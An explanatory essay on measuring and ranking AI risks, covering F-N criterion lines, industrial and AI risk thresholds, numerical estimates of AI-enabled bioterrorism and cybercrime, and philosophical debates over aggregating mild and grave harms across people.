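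Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 5 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills 50. For N from 1 to 5, both accidents kill at least N people, so F(N) = 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. For N from 6 to 50, only the larger one does, so F(N) = 0.001. Above 50, F(N) is zero. Adding up F(N) for every value of N gives the expected deaths per year, here 5 × 0.011 + 45 × 0.001 = 0.1.

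The curve for B is a flat line at 0.001 that extends to a million deaths. A's victims die in separate events, so F(1) is 1,000 a year and F(2) is zero. C's curve has the same shape as A's but starts at 50 a year.

Regulators can draw a *criterion line* on the graph and require the curve to stay below it:

**C(N) = L ÷ N^α**

L is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and α is how steeply the line falls on logarithmic axes. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2.

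### British and Dutch limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits on individual and societal risk from other industries. In British nuclear safety, the limit on an individual's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the goal is 1 in a million. The Dutch nuclear limit on societal risk allows accidents that kill at least 10 people no more than once in 100,000 years. The limit has a slope of 2, meaning that the allowed frequency falls 100-fold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

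Britain's limit for major industrial sites comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, makes decisions. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE gave only this one point, so the British column below assumes a line through it with a slope of 1.

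| Deaths in one accident | British industrial sites | Dutch nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| **10 or more** | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| **100 or more** | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| **1,000 or more** | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

At 1,000 deaths, the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000. The industries are different, but some of the gap comes from the slope, which is a choice about how much worse to rate a disaster than a series of small accidents.

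HSE estimated the societal risk around Britain's 1,400 or so major-hazard installations and found that about 50 exceeded the limit, but it did not treat this as grounds for closing them. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers such sites, described a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk. Operators were to make affordable improvements voluntarily and could leave larger ones until old equipment needed replacing.

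These limits apply to single sites, so they give only a rough idea of how regulators might treat an AI system with users around the world. B would break the Dutch societal limit, since its chance of killing at least 10 people is 100 times too high. C would break the British individual limit by the same factor. A would meet both limits, because nobody's risk is above 1 in a million and no single event kills 10 people. Yet it kills 1,000 people a year, as many as B does on average. A regulator would need a limit on total expected deaths to prohibit it.

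### What a steep line implies

A steep slope expresses aversion to disasters. The engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj quantifies this aversion in *F-N Criterion lines*, showing that a slope of α is equivalent to counting an accident with N deaths as if it had killed N^α people in separate accidents.

With a slope of 2, 1,000 deaths in one accident therefore count as a million. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, the accident costs 7 billion francs without the extra weight and 7 trillion with it. A slope of 3 raises the cost to 7,000 trillion, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year.

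Disasters cause harms beyond deaths, such as abandoned land and lost trust. Høj recommends estimating those harms directly instead of choosing a slope and hoping it represents them. This seems right for AI too, although nobody has much data on the indirect harms of an AI disaster.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that criterion lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results, whatever slope a regulator chooses.

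The unreasonable results come from judging a system only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. If the line has a slope of 1 and L = 0.01, a plant with only one possible accident, just touching the line, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. Høj compares it with a plant whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000. That plant causes 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075, expected deaths a year. Both plants are only just acceptable, although the second causes about 7.5 times as many expected deaths.

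The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, measure how close a system is to failing by the largest value of F(N) ÷ C(N). A result of 1 means that the system is just tolerable, and anything higher means it fails. Their example uses the line C(N) = 1/N and two systems:

- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, so it scores 0.1 × 10 = 1.
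- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100 people, so it scores 0.01 × 100 = 1.

Each system is just tolerable alone. The limit for the two together is 1/N + 1/N = 2/N. At N = 10 their combined frequency is 0.11, and dividing it by the limit gives 0.11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.55. At N = 100 the result is 0.5. The pair scores 0.55 and passes easily, although neither system has changed.

The same arithmetic could let an operator get two intolerable plants judged tolerable by submitting them as one system. If both systems had accidents one and a half times as often, each would score 1.5 and fail, but together they would score 0.825 and pass.

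Evans and Verlander instead propose minimising expected disutility, which means scoring how bad each accident would be, multiplying each score by the accident's probability and adding up the results. By this measure, two systems with one expected death each have two in total, which exactly meets a combined limit of two.

Evans and Verlander's rule can treat B as worse than A, as many people would, because the measure of badness doesn't have to be the number of deaths. This weakens one defence of criterion lines, which is that expected deaths can't distinguish A from B. If an accident with N deaths counted as N^1.1, B would come out about four times as bad as A. The extra weight for disasters would be explicit, and adding two systems together would still give consistent results.

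A regulator might also reply that it assesses one site at a time and never combines them. HSE's refusal to enforce the societal limit alone suggests that it used the limit as a prompt for closer study, where some inconsistency does less harm. Assessing one site at a time works better for chemical plants, which have clear physical boundaries, than for AI. An assessor could define an AI system as one model, all of a company's models, or every product built on them, and that choice could determine whether the system passes.

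### Risk thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly avoid these calculations. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they still use *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply, as a substitute for likelihood and severity. Many companies also consider *marginal risk*, the increase over some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than those already available, the total risk can keep growing without any single release looking dangerous.

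Koessler and colleagues propose that developers also set *risk thresholds*, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They recommend three steps:

1. Define risk thresholds, as a principled basis for decisions.
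2. Use them, with models of how harm could happen, to decide where the capability thresholds should be.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making the decisions themselves.

The last step is there because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A developer can test whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack. To estimate the resulting harm, it would also need to know how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If the risk threshold is strict, a guess about any of these could determine whether the model meets it.

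Koessler and colleagues still want risk thresholds because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. Without some idea of an acceptable risk, no one has a principled way to choose between a strict capability threshold and a loose one. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set acceptable levels of risk for the public, and that risk thresholds should be used more directly as risk estimates improve.

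In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) are less comfortable relying on capabilities. A developer that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Testing capabilities one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Both points support at least estimating risk, but neither shows that the estimates are reliable enough to overrule a capability test.

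### The Oxford risk tiers

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) put more weight on numbers in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. After a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, they proposed sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier. They illustrated this with four pairs of likelihood and harm.

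| | Relatively insignificant harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | 85% chance | 1% chance |
| **Unacceptable** | 95% chance | 5% chance |

The figures are only an example, but if a single limit on expected harm separates the rows, they imply that a serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as an insignificant one. An 85 per cent chance of the insignificant harm must carry less expected harm than a 5 per cent chance of the serious one, so the serious harm must be more than 17 times as bad. A 1 per cent chance of the serious harm must carry less expected harm than a 95 per cent chance of the insignificant one, so the serious harm must be less than 95 times as bad.

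That range might suit a broken finger and a lost hand, but not an annoyance and a death. If the serious harm were 1,000 times as bad as the minor one, a risk with an expected harm of 10 units would be acceptable under the table, while one with an expected harm of 0.95 would not. So anyone using such a table would need to define the harms before choosing the percentages. Caputo and colleagues do say that each category should correspond to a quantitative measure.

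They recommend numerical estimates for risks that resemble those other industries already manage. Cybersecurity is their main example, since there are records of past attacks and smaller AI-assisted attacks will probably come before larger ones. For some other risks, the margins of error would be unacceptably wide. The outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary too much for a useful estimate of severity, and damage to fundamental rights or to the public's access to reliable information may be impossible to quantify.

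For these risks, Caputo and colleagues would use *scenarios*, which are descriptions of how a harm could unfold. A system belongs in the top tier if the whole scenario could come true, and in a lower tier if only part of it could. They would use capability tests only as a last resort, for risks that nobody can describe well enough to write a scenario.

Borderline cases should go into the higher tier. Caputo and colleagues call this margin a safety buffer, and want it wider where measurements are less accurate and where the potential harm is greater. They also point out that society bears the risk from all AI companies at once. Ten developers could each stay within a limit but together expose the public to nearly ten times the risk that one would.

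### Numerical estimates of AI risk

Some researchers have tried to produce the estimates that such tiers would need. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group. It compares estimates for a baseline with estimates for a future in which AI systems can help much more with such an attack and nobody has added safeguards.

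| | Baseline | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets give 90 per cent ranges. For expected deaths with more capable AI, the top of the range is about 250 times the bottom. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and made their own estimates, with a median of 8,000 deaths and a range of 550 to 250,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they had read Righetti's analysis first and also lacked past cases to learn from.

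The risk resembles case B, since most years would have no epidemic but one bad year could cause millions of deaths. The 14,000 is also a median, so half of the simulated estimates are above it. Because the high estimates are so far above the median, the mean would be well above 14,000, and a decision based on expected harm should use the mean.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues found the same lopsidedness in cybercrime. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which estimates a yearly loss in dollars:

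**Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

Nine human experts estimated how AI would change each factor for one kind of ransomware attack. A few very high estimates pulled the mean loss above the middle half of the results. The researchers also had a language model simulate five experts, and its estimates of the increase were sometimes less than a tenth of the human ones. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

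Industrial regulators have had similar trouble. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that different models can give the same plant different levels of risk. The Netherlands responded by standardising its method, because it considered comparable results more important than exactly correct ones. A standard method for AI would let regulators compare developers, but the results could all be wrong in the same direction.

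When a few extreme outcomes dominate the mean, a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a certain amount. Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed their method to estimate probabilities of this kind, such as the chance that yearly cyber damage will exceed a given dollar amount. The F-N curve applies the same idea to single accidents, and the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues applied it to catastrophic harm. But Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as job market disruption.

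In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm to decide where a capability threshold should be, which is the second of Koessler and colleagues' steps. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and estimate how much a model could add if anyone could use it. By their central figures, developers would have to cut the public's effective access to about 1.5 per cent of full access to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, which implies extra harm of about $67 billion a year with full access. If the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the uncertainty about present damage alone would give a range of about $13 billion to $133 billion for that figure.

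The researchers don't make their proposed threshold depend on the dollar figure because most of the other inputs are their own judgements. A model would cross the lowest threshold once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This simpler measure is also uncertain, since 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to set a numerical threshold.

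The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law and applies to a single incident, whereas the estimate is the total for a whole year's attacks, a mismatch that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. A thousand frauds costing $2 million each would total $2 billion without any of them reaching the legal limit.

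## Mild harm to many against grave harm to few

Any scale that adds up harm across people implies that some number of mild harms equals one grave harm. Suppose that a death costs 40 life years (DALYs) and that a day of mild distress has an illustrative disability weight of 0.03, so it costs 3 per cent of a healthy day. Then:

**(40 × 365.25) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 487,000 days of mild distress per death**

On this scale, leaving 500,000 people mildly distressed for a day is worse than killing someone. A weight ten times smaller would raise the threshold to 4.87 million people. Any weight above zero leaves some threshold, so an assessor who thinks no amount of distress is as bad as a death can't express that view by choosing a smaller weight.

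The scale doesn't always rank mild harm to many people as worse than grave harm to a few. The five patients who died from a wrong drug dose lost 100 life years. If the irritation of a misheard voice command also had a weight of 0.03, twenty million users who each lost half a minute would lose about 0.6 life years in total. But if each of them were distressed for a whole day at the same weight, the total would be about 1,640 life years, and the scale would rank their distress as about 16 times worse than the deaths.

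Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) uses two choices to distinguish the main positions on whether this is acceptable. In each, a rescuer can save either one person from death or a larger group from a lesser harm.

| | Death or many cases of paralysis | Death or many mild headaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Full aggregation** | Depends on the numbers | Depends on the numbers |
| **No aggregation** | Prevent the death | Prevent the death |
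| **Limited aggregation** | Depends on the numbers | Prevent the death |

Many people's intuitions match the bottom row, but it is the hardest position to turn into a consistent rule.

### Norcross on headaches and lives

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends full aggregation. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he imagines a vast number of people with minor headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, seem committed to the view that the killing is permissible if there are enough headaches. Norcross calls this claim "life for headaches" and argues that consequentialists should accept it.

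The argument is a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, since otherwise a single sprain would be worse than headaches for billions of people. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and the comparisons continue through graver injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If it takes 1,000 headaches to outweigh a sprain, 100 sprains to outweigh a broken ankle, 1,000 broken ankles to outweigh a mutilation, and 10 mutilations to outweigh a death, then multiplying these numbers gives a billion headaches for one death.

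An opponent could reject one of the links, most likely the one between death and severe mutilation. But that would imply that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who considers this seriously can believe it, and he finds rejecting a link between less severe harms even less plausible.

The other response is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, that is, to deny that X must be worse than Z whenever X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z. Norcross illustrates the problem with this response using a runaway trolley whose driver can choose one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then every choice is worse than another and the driver can't act rightly.

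The philosopher Larry Temkin is willing to consider giving up transitivity. One of his examples starts with two years of torture and ends with a mildly sore hangnail that lasts millions of years. Each step between them makes the pain slightly milder but much longer, and each seems to make things worse, yet the torture still seems worse than the hangnail. Norcross replies that nobody can trust their intuitions about such lengths of time. Minor miseries can also add up to something terrible. A long life of tasteless food, tedious work and a lumpy bed might not be worth living, while a mostly happy life that included two years of torture might be.

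Norcross also points to a trade-off that most people already accept. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, but few people think the government must impose one, even though higher limits mainly bring convenience. Norcross considers eight possible differences between this case and the headaches. One is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher limit, but bombing a city to kill unknown survivors is no better than killing survivors whose names are on a list. Another is that the government only lets the victims die, but letting a baby drown to deliver a headache cure on time seems about as wrong as killing for the same purpose.

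Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption and that the analogy is dubious. One weakness in the analogy is that most people who face the extra danger on the roads also get the extra convenience. Norcross notes that some victims are children or pedestrians, or die from the added pollution, which shows that the benefits don't reach everyone. But the difference still matters if a policy's justification depends on each person's own balance of risk and benefit.

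### Scanlon's transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment has crushed Jones's hand in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait until the match ends, but he will be in agony for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many millions of people are watching.

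The reason comes from Scanlon's *contractualism*, the theory that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must be personal. Each viewer can object to missing part of a match, but no viewer suffers everyone's combined disappointment, and Jones's objection is stronger than any single viewer's.

A strict version of contractualism has trouble when the harms are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can reach either a rock with five swimmers or a rock with one before the tide drowns them. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left behind, so tossing a coin might seem fairest. Contractualists can reply that the lifeguard should save the five, using the numbers to break the tie without adding up harms. One swimmer on each side would balance the other, and a coin toss would treat the remaining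 four as if they weren't there.

Tie-breaking doesn't help when the harms are almost equal. In an example based on Derek Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. Comparing individuals one at a time would favour sparing the one person, because that person would suffer a day longer than any of the million.

Scanlon thinks that if a lesser harm is still serious enough to be morally "relevant" to a greater one, it is appropriate to consider how many people would suffer each. This view partly accepts aggregation, and Tomlin notes that it is a challenge for Scanlon to fit it into contractualism.

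### Voorhoeve's limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns the idea of relevance into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has three main steps:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim to help. A claim is stronger if the person would gain more from the help and if they would otherwise be worse off.
2. Ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
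3. Choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the remaining claims, weighted by their strength.

The rule allows a rescuer to save many people from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one from death, but it doesn't allow any number of very minor harms to outweigh a death. Mild distress would therefore count for nothing against a death, whether it totalled 487,000 days or 487 billion, though the 487,000 days could count in full against a sprained wrist.

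Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes using sympathy to decide which claims are close enough. A claim counts if an observer could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most people could sympathise with someone who would rather avoid lifelong confinement to bed than save a stranger's life. They would have less sympathy for someone who would rather avoid a headache than save that life.

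This gives Voorhoeve an answer to Norcross's chain. Headaches are relevant to sprains, and mutilations to deaths, but headaches are not relevant to deaths. Voorhoeve's rule is also about whom to help, not which outcome is worse, and Tomlin argues that there is much less reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive than "better than". Temkin's version concerns outcomes, so it has to give up the transitivity of "better than", which is harder to accept.

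Critics also object that adding a third option can reverse a choice between the other two. Suppose a rescuer should help 100 people with a mild impairment before 10 with a severe one. If a dying person also needs help, the mild impairments stop counting, and the rescuer should now help the 10. Defenders such as Voorhoeve reply that the reversal is justified because letting someone die to prevent mild impairments would be disrespectful to that person, but letting them die to prevent enough severe ones would not.

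### Tomlin's objection from mixed groups

Tomlin finds this reply convincing, but rejects limited aggregation because of how it handles groups whose members face different harms. In his cases, severe impairments are relevant to a death, and ten of them outweigh one death. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. Mild impairments are not relevant to a death.

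Voorhoeve's rule compares each claim with "the strongest competing claim", which could mean two things. On one reading, only claims on the other side are competing claims. Suppose Group A is one dying person, Group B is ten people with severe impairments, and Group B narrowly wins. Then one person with a mild impairment joins Group A, and a billion people with the same impairment join Group B. The newcomer in Group A counts because the strongest claim in Group B is a severe impairment, while the billion don't count because the strongest claim in Group A is a death. The single newcomer could therefore tip the choice to Group A.

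The other reading compares every claim with the strongest one on either side. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat heading for 100 people with mild impairments instead of 10 with severe ones. The crew then learn that someone in the larger group is also dying, which gives them even more reason to go there. But on this reading, the death makes the 100 mild claims irrelevant, and the ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew should turn round.

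Tomlin tries two more complicated readings, but on each, adding a person in need can make a group less worth saving. He suspects that no version can both treat equal claims equally and avoid this result. *The relevance view* (Mann 2021) defends the reading that compares each claim only with claims on the other side.

Another objection bears more directly on ranking risks. Voorhoeve's rule applies to claims that can't both be met, but most budgets don't force such a choice. A hospital with $1 million could pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each, a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each, or one operation and half a billion pills. No two patients are strictly in competition, so the rule doesn't determine how to spend the money.

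The rule is awkward to apply to budgets. Suppose a hospital can save a dying patient cheaply and use the rest of its budget either to treat a few severe impairments at great expense or to treat a huge number of mild ones cheaply. If the dying patient's claim makes the mild impairments irrelevant, the hospital should save that patient and spend the rest on the severe ones. But once the dying patient is safe, respect for that person is no longer a reason to ignore the mild impairments. A team working through a list of risks is usually in the same position as the hospital, since it can fix several of them.

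### Horton's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Horton raised another problem in 2018, which he called a fatal dilemma. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) restates it with four harms. In this version, lost limbs are relevant to a death but lost fingers are not, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia.

| | Side 1 | Side 2 | Whom to save |
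|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Side 2 |
| **Second choice** | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Side 2 |
| **Both choices combined** | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | ? |

Limited aggregation favours preventing one death over preventing 1,000 lost fingers. If the answer to the combined choice is side 2, adding 100 cases of paraplegia to the death and only five lost limbs to the fingers reverses that preference, which is strange because the side with the death gained more people with graver harms. If the answer is side 1, two groups that lose separately win when combined.

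Hart agrees that the reversal would be devastating, but accepts that two groups that each lose alone can win together. Combinations often behave differently from their parts, as when a football team with the weaker player in every position wins because its members play well together. Hart proposes matching each harm with the closest one on the other side. The paraplegia then cancels out the lost limbs, which leaves the death to be weighed against only lost fingers, so the rescuer should save side 1.

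Horton objected that the right choice could then depend on the length of someone's arms. If each choice has its own pair of buttons, a person whose arms are long enough to press a button in both pairs at once might have to save different people than someone who must press them one after the other. Hart replies that it matters whether the choices are linked, not when the person presses the buttons. In the combined case, saving the people with lost limbs rules out saving those with paraplegia. Horton's two choices are not linked in this way, so they are separate.

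This reply is plausible for rescues, but it makes the ranking depend on which decisions an assessor treats as linked. Reviewing two products separately could favour different people than reviewing them together would, even if the reviewers agreed about every harm.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, applies limited aggregation to repeated decisions involving risk. Suppose an official must choose 100 million times between curing one person's migraine and removing a one-in-ten-million risk of death for someone else. Curing the migraine seems reasonable each time, but if the official always does so, 100 million migraines are cured and about ten people die. Limited aggregation forbids making the same trade in a single decision.

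Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that similar arguments work without risk. Wu thinks the conflict is really with certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and that there are independent reasons to reject those principles. When a developer releases many products, each with a tiny risk, someone still has to decide in practice whether to judge the releases one by one or together.

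### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Most of the cases so far have involved harms that are certain to occur. When harms are only probable, contractualists have to choose when to measure people's objections. They can do so *ex ante*, based on each person's prospects before anyone acts, or *ex post*, based on how people actually fare afterwards.

Frick (2015) defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) explains this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, using Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

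| | Effect | Expected deaths | Strongest objection beforehand | Strongest objection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine 1** | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| **Vaccine 2** | Each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying, and the rest are unharmed | 1,000 | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| **Vaccine 3** | 1,000 known children die, and the rest are unharmed | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

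The *ex ante* view ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. The *ex post* view ranks Vaccine 1 first and probably ranks the other two equally, because children die in both cases.

Frick's main argument starts with a single child. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose Vaccine 2. Every other child is in the same position, so the doctors can justify the choice to each of them separately, without adding up benefits across children, even though about 1,000 will die.

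By the same reasoning, the 487,000 figure can also describe a risk to one person. If a death means losing 40 years of healthy life, a 1 in 487,000 risk of death is an expected loss of 0.03 healthy days, the same as the loss from a day of mild distress. Someone could accept trading one for the other within their own life and still deny that other people's distress could outweigh their death.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) combines aggregation with a trade between small risks and mild harms to argue that one death is better than five million headaches. First, one death is better than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, which would kill five on average. Second, that risk is better than a day of moderate headache for all five million. An *ex ante* contractualist could accept the second step, because everyone prefers the tiny risk to the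 headache, but could not accept the first, because no one at such a small risk has as strong an objection as a person facing certain death. An *ex post* contractualist would reject the second step, since at least one of the five million would almost certainly die.

### Known and unknown victims

Rüger objects that the *ex ante* view gives too much weight to what people know. Suppose doctors have tested the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom Vaccine 3 will fail, but have lost the records. Any child could now be one of the 1,000, so each has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, and the vaccine becomes acceptable on this view. If the doctors recover the records, it becomes unacceptable again, although the same children would die.

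Another of Rüger's cases involves a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 stronger boxes, permanently disfiguring the people in them. Rüger rates life after disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has these prospects:

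- **One death:** (25 × 10 + 0) ÷ 26 ≈ 9.62
- **25 disfigurements:** (25 × 9.5 + 10) ÷ 26 ≈ 9.52

The *ex ante* view now favours the death, only because nobody can see through the glass.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes using objective risk instead of what people know. The hostage in the weak box would then face certain death even if the boxes were opaque. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this kind exist, and an official who doesn't know them would still have to decide.

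People's intuitions about known victims are mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ambulance policies devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if that saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them, even if braking meant that five patients would die. Some contractualists therefore combine the two views. Walen (2020) argues in *Risks and weak aggregation* that different kinds of case need different models of risk, and would judge prospects beforehand when people's claims don't conflict.

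### Small risks for everyone or large risks for a few

The choice between these views can reverse the ranking of the two systems compared earlier, the assistant with a billion users and the dosing tool with 5,000 patients.

| | Assistant | Dosing tool | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected deaths** | 1,000 | 50 | Assistant |
| **Strongest objection beforehand** | 1 in a million chance of death | 1 in 100 chance of death | Dosing tool |
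| **Strongest objection afterwards** | Death | Death | Equal, or the assistant if numbers break ties |

The views also differ when a harm is unlikely and the group is small. If 100 people with a rare condition each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of a fault, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths, or 4 life years, far below the 1,640 life years that twenty million people would lose through a day of mild distress.

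Before any harm occurs, each patient's expected loss is 40 life years × 0.001, or about 15 healthy days. Each distressed person loses 0.03 days. A patient's objection is therefore almost 500 times as strong as a distressed person's, and it would be just as strong if only ten people had the condition.

An *ex post* view protects these patients less reliably. If it gives full weight to a death only when someone is almost certain to die, its protection depends on the size of the group. At least one death is almost certain among 10,000 such patients but unlikely among 100, even though each patient faces the same risk. An *ex post* theory could avoid this by treating a possible death as certain, but it might then forbid driving, since someone in a large city will eventually die in an accident that was nobody's fault.

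The *ex ante* view can go wrong in the opposite direction. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 100 workers are in a field with an unexploded mine. One person can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia. If the mine isn't disarmed, one of the workers will suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each worker has a 1 per cent chance of that injury, so each has an objection only a tenth as strong as that of the person facing pneumonia. Because the *ex ante* view considers each person's prospects separately, it excuses that person from disarming the mine, even though one of the workers is then certain to suffer the much worse harm.

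Rare disasters raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people instead of certain harm of the same kind to a few. Preventing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths would save 1,000 lives in expectation, but most common versions of the *ex ante* and *ex post* views would favour saving even one person from certain death instead. Francis considers this a mistake, without accepting that trivial harms can outweigh a death.

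### Rose's prevention paradox

Public health officials face a similar conflict between helping those in most danger and preventing the most cases. In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can account for more cases of disease than a few at high risk. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | People | Risk for each person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
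| **High-risk group** | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| **Everyone else** | 990,000 | 0.2% | 1,980 |

Someone in the high-risk group is 25 times as likely to get the disease, but about 80 per cent of cases occur outside it. A programme that halved the risk for everyone else would prevent 990 cases, whereas a perfect treatment for the high-risk group would prevent only 500.

Rose called this result the prevention paradox, because a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each participant. In this example, the larger programme reduces each participant's risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The treatment reduces each patient's risk by five percentage points, which is 50 times as much.

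John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes this as a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. *Ex ante* contractualism gives a reason to treat the high-risk group, and John finds that this matches people's intuitions in many such cases. But he argues that it may be impossible to reconcile the theory with all of their intuitions. For example, if "everyone else" numbered 990 million, the larger programme would prevent 990,000 cases, but the theory would still favour the 500.

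Rose's finding also shows why a risk register that lists only high-risk groups can leave out most of the harm. The finding doesn't determine how much priority those groups deserve, since two officials could agree on every number in the table and still choose different programmes.

### The matrix each position permits

| Position | Type of matrix | Role of breadth |
|---|---|---|
| **Full aggregation** | One scale for all harms | Can raise any harm above any other |
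| **No aggregation, judged afterwards** | A separate scale for each level of magnitude | Breaks ties between equally grave harms |
| **Limited aggregation** | Separate scales for groups of comparable harms | Counts only between harms that are close enough in magnitude |
| **No aggregation, judged beforehand** | A ceiling on individual risk | None, except perhaps to break ties |

Full aggregation, which adds up the harm to everyone affected, fits a matrix most easily. Each risk gets a total, which can be multiplied by its likelihood. The scale has to keep rising as more people are affected, and its users have to accept that enough days of distress will rank above a death.

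An assessor who judges outcomes without aggregating harms across people would rank them by severity, starting from the matrix's top row. Any death would rank above any number of lesser harms. Narrow rows would create Parfit's problem, because a slightly graver harm to one person would outrank an almost equal harm to each of a million people.

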